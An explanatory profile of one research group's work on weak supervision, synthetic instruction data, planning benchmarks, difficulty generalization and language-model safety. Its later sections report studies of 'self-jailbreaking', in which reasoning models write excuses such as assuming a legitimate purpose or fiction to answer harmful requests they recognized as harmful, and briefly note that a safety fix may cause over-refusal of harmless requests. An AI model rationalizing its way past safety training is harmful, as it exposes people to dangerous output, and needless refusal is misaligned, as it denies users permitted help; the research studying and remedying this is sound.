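The researchers translated existing labeling functions for three tasks into prompts for T0++. They compared the results with the original code and with labels from one direct question, such as whether the comment is spam. These are the scores of the final RoBERTa models:

| Task and measure | Functions in code | One direct question | Several questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube spam, accuracy | 94.9 | 58.7 | 92.0 |
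| Text-message spam, F1 | 92.4 | 83.2 | 91.8 |
| Married couples in the news, F1 | 37.9 | 41.5 | 62.9 |

Several narrow questions beat one broad question every time. The average gain of 7.1 points over code comes entirely from the married couples task, since code was slightly better on both spam tasks. On the couples task, T0++ scored 63.0 when it answered the direct question on the test sentences, without a smaller model in between. The whole pipeline got the same score, so the method produced a smaller model but not a more accurate one. It did improve accuracy on the spam tasks, where T0++ scored only 55.6 and 34.0 when used directly.

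The method's results also depended on the language model. With three of the smaller GPT-3 models, asking several questions beat asking one in only five of nine comparisons, and two of those gains were within the noise. The researchers left out the largest GPT-3 model because of its cost. The text-message task alone required 333,683 queries, one for each pairing of its 73 functions and 4,571 messages.

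Running the functions had thus gone from the least resource-intensive part of weak supervision to the most. Yu and Bach (2023) built the software Alfred to make it practical. Alfred groups queries of similar length to reduce wasted computation on padding, which raised throughput 2.9 times in their test. It also accepts images, as well as votes that only narrow down the answer. For example, if a model detects stripes, its vote can go to tiger and zebra together.

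Alfred can also correct for a model's bias toward certain answers regardless of the question. It measures the bias with an input that has no content, such as "N/A", and adjusts the votes. In an example with YouTube comments, the labels were 46.8% accurate with one direct question, 57.8% with several and 65.3% with several plus this correction. In the experiments of Smith and colleagues, the correction raised F1 for married couples from 44.9 to 62.9 but lowered accuracy on YouTube spam from 95.4% to 92.0%, so a user still needs some hand-labeled examples to know whether to switch it on.

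These experiments used models from 2022 or earlier. Later models follow instructions much better, so a single well-written prompt is now a harder baseline to beat.

### Bonito: turning plain text into training tasks

A hospital or law firm may have thousands of documents with no labels, and may not want to send them to an outside company's model. One option is to train an existing language model further to predict the words in these documents. In *Learning to Generate Instruction Tuning Datasets for Zero-Shot Task Adaptation*, Nayak, Nan and colleagues (2024) instead trained a model called Bonito to write exercises about such documents. Given a passage and a type of task, such as yes-no questions, Bonito writes a question and its answer. Another language model then trains on these pairs.

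To teach Bonito this, the group rearranged 38 data sets from the PromptSource collection. In the original data, a model receives a passage and a question and produces the answer. In the new version, it receives the passage and the task type and produces both the question and the answer. This gave 1.65 million examples, on which the group trained Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

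They tested the approach on seven data sets, including medical abstracts, privacy policies and contracts. The table shows the average F1. (For tasks that ask for an answer from the passage, F1 measures the overlap in words with the correct answer.)

| Model | No extra training | Training on raw text | Training on Bonito's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 27.6 | 32.0 | 66.7 |
| Llama 2 | 23.4 | 28.1 | 59.7 |
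| Mistral-Instruct | 36.1 | 38.7 | 66.6 |
| Mistral, tuned on the prompt collection | 52.8 | 52.0 | 67.9 |
| Llama 2, tuned on the prompt collection | 42.4 | 38.2 | 63.1 |

For the last two models, training on raw text undid some of the earlier instruction tuning. Bonito's tasks helped all five, but much of the gain may have little to do with knowledge of medicine or law. Mistral-Instruct's score on questions about *New York Times* articles rose from 19.7 to 80.1, largely because it stopped giving chatty answers where the test expected a few words from the text.

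Nayak and colleagues checked this by first training two versions of Mistral on general examples of the same task types. These models scored 70.0 and 67.5. Further training on Bonito's tasks added nothing to the first score and 0.9 points to the second, while tasks from a version of Bonito specialized in the task types added 0.5 and 2.5 points. Most of the improvement in the table therefore seems to come from learning the form of the task, and only a small part from the specialist text. The improvement is still useful to someone with no labels, but these results suggest first trying a model that already handles the task type.

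The quality of the exercises was another limit. GPT-4o gave the same answer as Bonito on about 73% of 300 questions Bonito had written. Some disagreements were Bonito's errors, such as answering "yes" or "no" when the passage did not contain the answer. In others, both answers were plausible.

### Planetarium: checking what a specification means

Some tasks, such as planning, call for a guaranteed solution rather than a likely one. A planning program must find a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. GPT-4 solved only 35% of simple planning problems in a 2023 test by other researchers. Traditional planning programs are fast and their plans are always correct, but they only accept problems written in a formal language called PDDL, which few people can write. An obvious approach is to have a language model translate the user's request into PDDL and a traditional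 program find the plan.

Earlier tests of such translations checked whether a planner could solve them. If a user asks for a tower of three blocks and the model specifies a tower of two, the planner will succeed and the test will count the translation as correct. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) therefore checks whether the translation describes the same problem as a correct specification. Max Zuo and Francisco Piedrahita Velez are doctoral students whom Bach advises jointly with Littman, who is also a coauthor.

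Comparing the two texts line by line does not work, because many specifications can describe one problem. Suppose there are only three blocks, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. Adding "C is on the table" and "nothing is on A" changes the text but not the problem, since both statements must be true anyway. Zuo and colleagues call two problems equivalent if some one-to-one renaming $f$ of the basic facts turns one into the other. If $s_0$ is the starting state and $S_g$ the set of all states that satisfy the goal, this requires

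$$s_0' = f(s_0), \qquad S_g' = \{f(s) : s \in S_g\},$$

and the possible states and actions must match in the same way. Their algorithm first adds to each goal every fact that must hold whenever the goal does. It then draws each problem as a graph that connects facts to the objects they mention, and tests whether the two graphs have the same structure. The researchers proved that this gives the right answer in every case the benchmark covers. If the user did not care which blocks to use, a second mode accepts any choice of blocks.

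The benchmark contains 145,918 pairs of descriptions and correct specifications. Without task-specific training, GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL for 96.1% of the problems it was tested on, and a planner could solve 94.4%, but only 24.8% were correct. About seven in ten of its translations would have passed the older test and produced a plan for the wrong problem. These scores date from 2024 and are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but the older test has the same flaw whichever model is tested. The main limitation is that the group worked out an efficient way to complete the goals for only three kinds of puzzle: stacking blocks, moving balls with a gripper, and a simplified version of painting floor tiles.

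### Do easy examples teach hard tasks?

Easy examples are usually cheaper to label than hard ones, so training models on easy examples could reduce labeling costs if they learned to do hard tasks too. Earlier findings conflicted on whether they do. Peter Hase and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained on easy data did almost as well on hard problems as models trained on hard data. Other researchers found that hard data worked best, or that models improved most on problems about as hard as their training data.

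Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, a paper that Bach's group had accepted at the 2026 EACL conference, suspected that the definition of difficulty was part of the trouble. Most earlier studies had relied at least partly on human judgments, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps. The group used *item response theory*, which testing companies use to grade exam questions, with language models in place of students. In its simplest form, the probability that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly depends only on the model's ability $\theta_j$ and the question's difficulty $\beta_i$:

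$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and one that is a point better has a 73% chance. The group estimated these values from public results for six English data sets covering mathematics, science and reasoning, with more than 4,000 models for each. The difficulty scores matched human measures of difficulty poorly. The strongest correlation was 0.56, with answer length in a set of competition mathematics problems. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, questions with longer answers were slightly easier for the models.

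The group sorted each data set into ten equal bins by difficulty, then trained seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. Training helped less as the gap in difficulty between the training and test bins grew, and with a large gap, models sometimes did worse than before training. This happened whether the training questions were easier or harder than the test questions. On BBH, a set of varied reasoning puzzles, training on the hardest questions lowered scores on easy ones.

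Kordi and colleagues give two main reasons why earlier work may have overestimated the transfer. If people decide which questions are hard, the "hard" set may contain many that are easy for models, so success on it is weak evidence of transfer. And with only two or three levels of difficulty, most of the training and test questions are close in difficulty.

But the bins were small. The science data set ARC has 1,170 questions, so each model trained on only about 117 of them. These models gained almost nothing at any level of difficulty, which may be because the training was too short to have an effect rather than because the effect failed to carry over. The group also used only ordinary training on correct answers. Two of the studies it questions used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and receives a reward for good ones, and their results could differ for that reason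 alone. The group also did not test mixtures of bins, which are closer to how people build training sets.

They recommend including a range of difficulties in both training and test data. The evidence for doing so in test data is fairly direct. Training on hard questions could leave performance on easy ones unchanged or worse, so a high score on a benchmark of only very hard problems does not guarantee that a model can handle simple ones.

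## Research with Zheng-Xin Yong on the safety training of language models

Bach and his doctoral student Zheng-Xin Yong have studied *safety training*, which is meant to make a language model refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful output. They wanted to know whether its effects carry over from English to other languages, and whether they last when developers later train the model on something else.

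Yong co-authored the 2022 T0 and PromptSource papers. On a personal website, Yong describes early work on low-resource languages, which have little text for training models. Yong, who is Malaysian, contributed to language research on Southeast Asia and helped develop Aya, a multilingual model whose paper won a 2024 best-paper award from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). By the spring of 2026 Yong had moved further into safety, as a fellow in Constellation's Astra Fellowship, a five-month AI safety research program in Berkeley.

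For Bach, low-resource languages were another case of too few training labels. In 2024 Yong, Cristina Menghini and Bach published LexC-Gen, which uses a language model and a bilingual dictionary to generate training data for languages with extremely little text. Safety training also needs examples, which are just as scarce in most languages. In 2023 the same three researchers had found that GPT-4's safety training worked poorly in low-resource languages, and their paper won the best-paper award at SoLaR, a workshop on socially responsible language modelling.

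### Less toxic output in 17 languages

In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) found that one kind of safety training does not need examples in every language. They wanted to stop models from continuing a text with toxic language, such as insults and threats. Earlier methods needed toxic and harmless samples in each language, which researchers usually had to translate from English. Xiaochen Li and Yong, the joint first authors, trained the models only on English samples.

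They trained the models with *direct preference optimization* (DPO) on 24,576 English prompts, each with one toxic and one harmless continuation. DPO adjusts a model so that the preferred continuation, here the harmless one, becomes more probable relative to the other. They then gave the models prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations, in 17 languages including Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Russian. Each model generated 25 short continuations per prompt, and Perspective API, an automatic scorer, rated their toxicity. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic, averaged over the languages.

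| Model | Parameters | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT | 1.3 billion | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM | 1.7 billion | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM | 7.1 billion | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 | 8 billion | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less, but probably not because of their size, since the group adjusted all the parameters of the two small models and less than 2% of those in the others. After the training, all six models produced somewhat less fluent text by an automatic measure, and the output of the Llama and Aya models became less varied. However, the larger BLOOM model kept its scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests in the four languages the group checked.

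To find out why English examples were enough, Li and colleagues looked inside mGPT. Part of each layer in such a model is a sum over thousands of *neurons*:

$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_j \sigma(u_j\cdot x)\,v_j$$

Here $x$ is the model's numerical representation of the text so far, and $u_j$ is the pattern that neuron $j$ detects. The function $\sigma$ lets strong matches through and mostly blocks weak ones. The neuron then adds the vector $v_j$ to the representation, which makes certain words more likely to come next.

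Using English comments labeled as toxic or not, the group identified 36 neurons, out of 196,608, that promote toxic words and become active on toxic prompts. Some of these neurons promote words with the same meaning in several languages. Turning down all 36, without any training, cut the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. After the English training, the same neurons were less active in every language. The training therefore seems to have worked in mGPT by reducing activity in a small set of neurons that the languages share. The group did most of these experiments only on mGPT, so the explanation is less certain for the larger models.

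The effect was weakest in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the four languages with the least text in mGPT's original training, and strongest in relatives of English such as Spanish, Dutch and German. Li and colleagues also measured how well mGPT's internal representations could match sentences to their English translations. Toxicity fell more in languages where the matching was more accurate, with a correlation of 0.73.

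These results are compatible with GPT-4's poor protection in low-resource languages, because refusing a request is a different task from avoiding toxic words. A model can avoid toxic words by suppressing the neurons that promote them, but to refuse, it has to identify a request's purpose and then do something other than answer. Other researchers had found that training models to refuse in English transfers poorly even to Chinese, which has plenty of text. Li and colleagues did not train models to refuse, so they did not test whether refusal depends on neurons that languages share less.

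The studies also covered different languages. Perspective API supports only languages with a medium or large amount of available text, so the group could not test the kind in which GPT-4 did badly. Judging by the results for Hindi and Korean, even the training against toxic output would probably transfer less well to such languages.

### How much safety research is about English

Bach also worked with Yong and three other researchers on a survey of the field, which Yong led. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications on language model safety that appeared at major ACL conferences and workshops from 2020 to 2024. English dominated, and its lead over other languages grew during those years. Even other languages with plenty of text received very little attention. Researchers who included other languages rarely studied one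 of them on its own, and papers about English often documented their choice of language poorly. Readers can easily assume that such a paper's results apply to language models in general, when they may hold only for English.

Yong and colleagues call for work on evaluating safety in more languages, generating training data for those languages, and learning when safety training in one language carries over to others. Yong and Bach had already worked on generating data with LexC-Gen and on carryover between languages with the toxicity study.

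A count of papers measures how much attention researchers give each language, not how safe models are in it. The count also leaves out safety work that companies do not publish and machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS, which hosted the workshop where the GPT-4 paper appeared. But it covers the main venues for language processing research, where languages other than English would probably get the most attention.

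### When reasoning training weakens refusals

Yong's recent work also concerns *reasoning models*, language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers often make one by taking a safety-trained model and training it further on mathematics or code. Although this material is harmless, several groups, including Yik Siu Chan with Yong and Bach, have reported that the resulting models were less safe than the originals.

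In *Self-Jailbreaking*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, Yong and Bach (2026) measured the loss and looked for its cause. They tested nine open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. The original models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 5% of the requests, while the reasoning models did so for 60% to 95%.

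A *jailbreak* is a trick that gets a model past its safety training. The users here tried no tricks, but in many cases the model's own written reasoning included an excuse for answering, such as an unsupported assumption that the user had a legitimate purpose or that the situation was fictional. Yong and Bach call this *self-jailbreaking*. In more than 85% of such cases, the model also correctly described the request as harmful in its reasoning.

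Yong and Bach also asked three of the reasoning models directly whether the requests were safe, and the models classified 95% to 99% of them as unsafe. But every request in the test was harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. The models' written reasoning is stronger evidence, because they raised the problem there without being asked.

Self-jailbreaking accounted for only 20% to 60% of the unsafe answers, depending on the model. Yong and Bach acknowledge that other mechanisms may have caused the rest.

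To study the cause more closely, they focused on s1.1-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that had learned to reason from only 1,000 worked problems. None of the most common excuses appeared in those problems, so the model had not simply copied them. They then compared the internal activity of the model's predecessor when it complied with a request and when it refused, and used the difference to measure a model's tendency to comply. They used cases in which the predecessor labeled requests as safe or unsafe to build a second measure, of how harmful a request appears to the model.

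By the first measure, the reasoning training had made s1.1-7B much more compliant, even before it began to reason about a request. In 102 cases that Yong and Bach had checked by hand, an excuse raised the compliance score by a further 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9. They also had the model rewrite the same sentence until it no longer contained an excuse, and the rewritten sentences changed either score by no more than 0.2 on average. When they artificially restored the perceived harmfulness after an excuse, the model refused more often.

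This differs from the usual account of why harmless training can damage safety, in which the new training overwrites the old and the model no longer refuses. In Yong and Bach's account, the model still identifies harmful requests but has become so compliant that it generates excuses for treating them as harmless. Their account also fits an earlier finding by other researchers that reasoning models become much safer when forced to answer without reasoning. The rewriting experiment is good evidence that the excuses themselves have an effect, at least in this one model. But since the model was already more compliant before it wrote any excuse, it might have answered some requests without one, which could explain part of the remaining unsafe answers.

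As a remedy, they tried adding safety examples to the 1,000 problems and repeating the reasoning training from the start. The examples came from STAR-1, a data set that shows a model reasoning about requests using AI companies' usage policies. With as few as 50 of them, the new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests on StrongREJECT and a second benchmark, and did as well as before on mathematics and science questions.

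The new model still made excuses in about 37% of its safe answers, but refused anyway. The safety examples had made it less compliant, which apparently mattered more than removing the excuses. A less compliant model might also refuse some harmless requests, which tests of mathematics and science would not reveal.

The 60% to 95% figures apply to open-weight models whose developers had mostly trained them for ability alone. Companies can include safety in reasoning training, as OpenAI did in a method it published in 2024, so commercial models may behave quite differently. The open-weight models also had only 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for reasoning in the safety tests, compared with up to 8,000 in the mathematics and science tests.

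Automated grading adds some uncertainty. A language model rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the cutoff for an unsafe answer was 2, so the count can include answers far from the worst grade. GPT-5 was used to detect the excuses. On 250 examples that Yong and Bach labeled by hand, 93.9% of the cases it flagged were real, and it found 93.0% of the real ones. Errors of that size could shift the estimates of self-jailbreaking by a few points, but they would not explain why unsafe answers rose from under 5% to at least 60%.

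### An independent study of the same failure

In October 2025, the same month Yong and Bach first posted their paper, a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences posted a study of a similar failure under almost the same name, "self-jailbreak". The study, *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), appeared in the Findings of the ACL the following July. The group took 2,000 prompts from a different benchmark, WildJailbreak, and used one language model to judge whether each answer was harmful and another to judge whether the reasoning had identified the risk. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analyzed, the model's reasoning had identified the harm, but the model still gave a harmful answer. For DeepSeek-R1, a large open-weight reasoning model, the share was 93.7%.

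These shares are well above Yong and Bach's 20% to 60%, but the two groups counted different things. In more than half of the cases that Mao and colleagues found, the model's reasoning justified answering by adding a warning. The pattern closest to Yong and Bach's main examples, reinterpreting the request as innocent, made up 41% of DeepSeek-R1's cases, or about 38% of all its unsafe answers, which is within Yong and Bach's range. WildJailbreak also tests how well models resist jailbreaks, so some of the excuses may have come from the prompt rather than the model.

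The two papers agree less about how unsafe reasoning models are. Mao and colleagues also used StrongREJECT, but three Qwen3 reasoning models had unsafe scores of only 12 to 14 out of 100 before any additional safety training. Differences in grading may explain part of the gap with Yong and Bach's 60% to 95%. Some developers' training probably also preserves refusals much better than others'. If so, reasoning training commonly weakens refusals, but the size of the effect varies.

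Mao and colleagues' remedy takes more work. Starting from 15,000 harmful requests, they had each model rewrite the faulty steps in its own reasoning, or add a step that checks them, and then trained it on the corrected text. For the largest Qwen3 model they trained, rewriting lowered the average unsafe score on five tests from 39.8 to 6.1, while the average score on four reasoning and coding tests fell only from 85.8 to 84.9. Training the same model on STAR-1 lowered the unsafe score to 14.9 but also lowered the reasoning and coding score by almost nine points. Yong and Bach saw no such loss with STAR-1, possibly because they mixed a few of its examples into the reasoning training instead of adding a separate round afterward. They also used a different model, so the comparison does not show which remedy is better.

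### Joint recommendations and Bach's own statements

Yong and Bach urge developers of open reasoning models to include safety examples in training from the start. Their evidence supports this fairly well, since the examples require few resources and both studies found that additional safety training greatly reduced unsafe answers. They tested mostly in English and leave open whether their findings apply to other languages.

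The paper's two authors give this advice jointly, as the survey's five authors do with their recommendations. Both sets of advice concern how researchers and developers should train and test models, and neither commits Bach personally to a view on AI regulation or catastrophic risks from AI. On his homepage, he states a broader aim in his own name, which is to save people effort.
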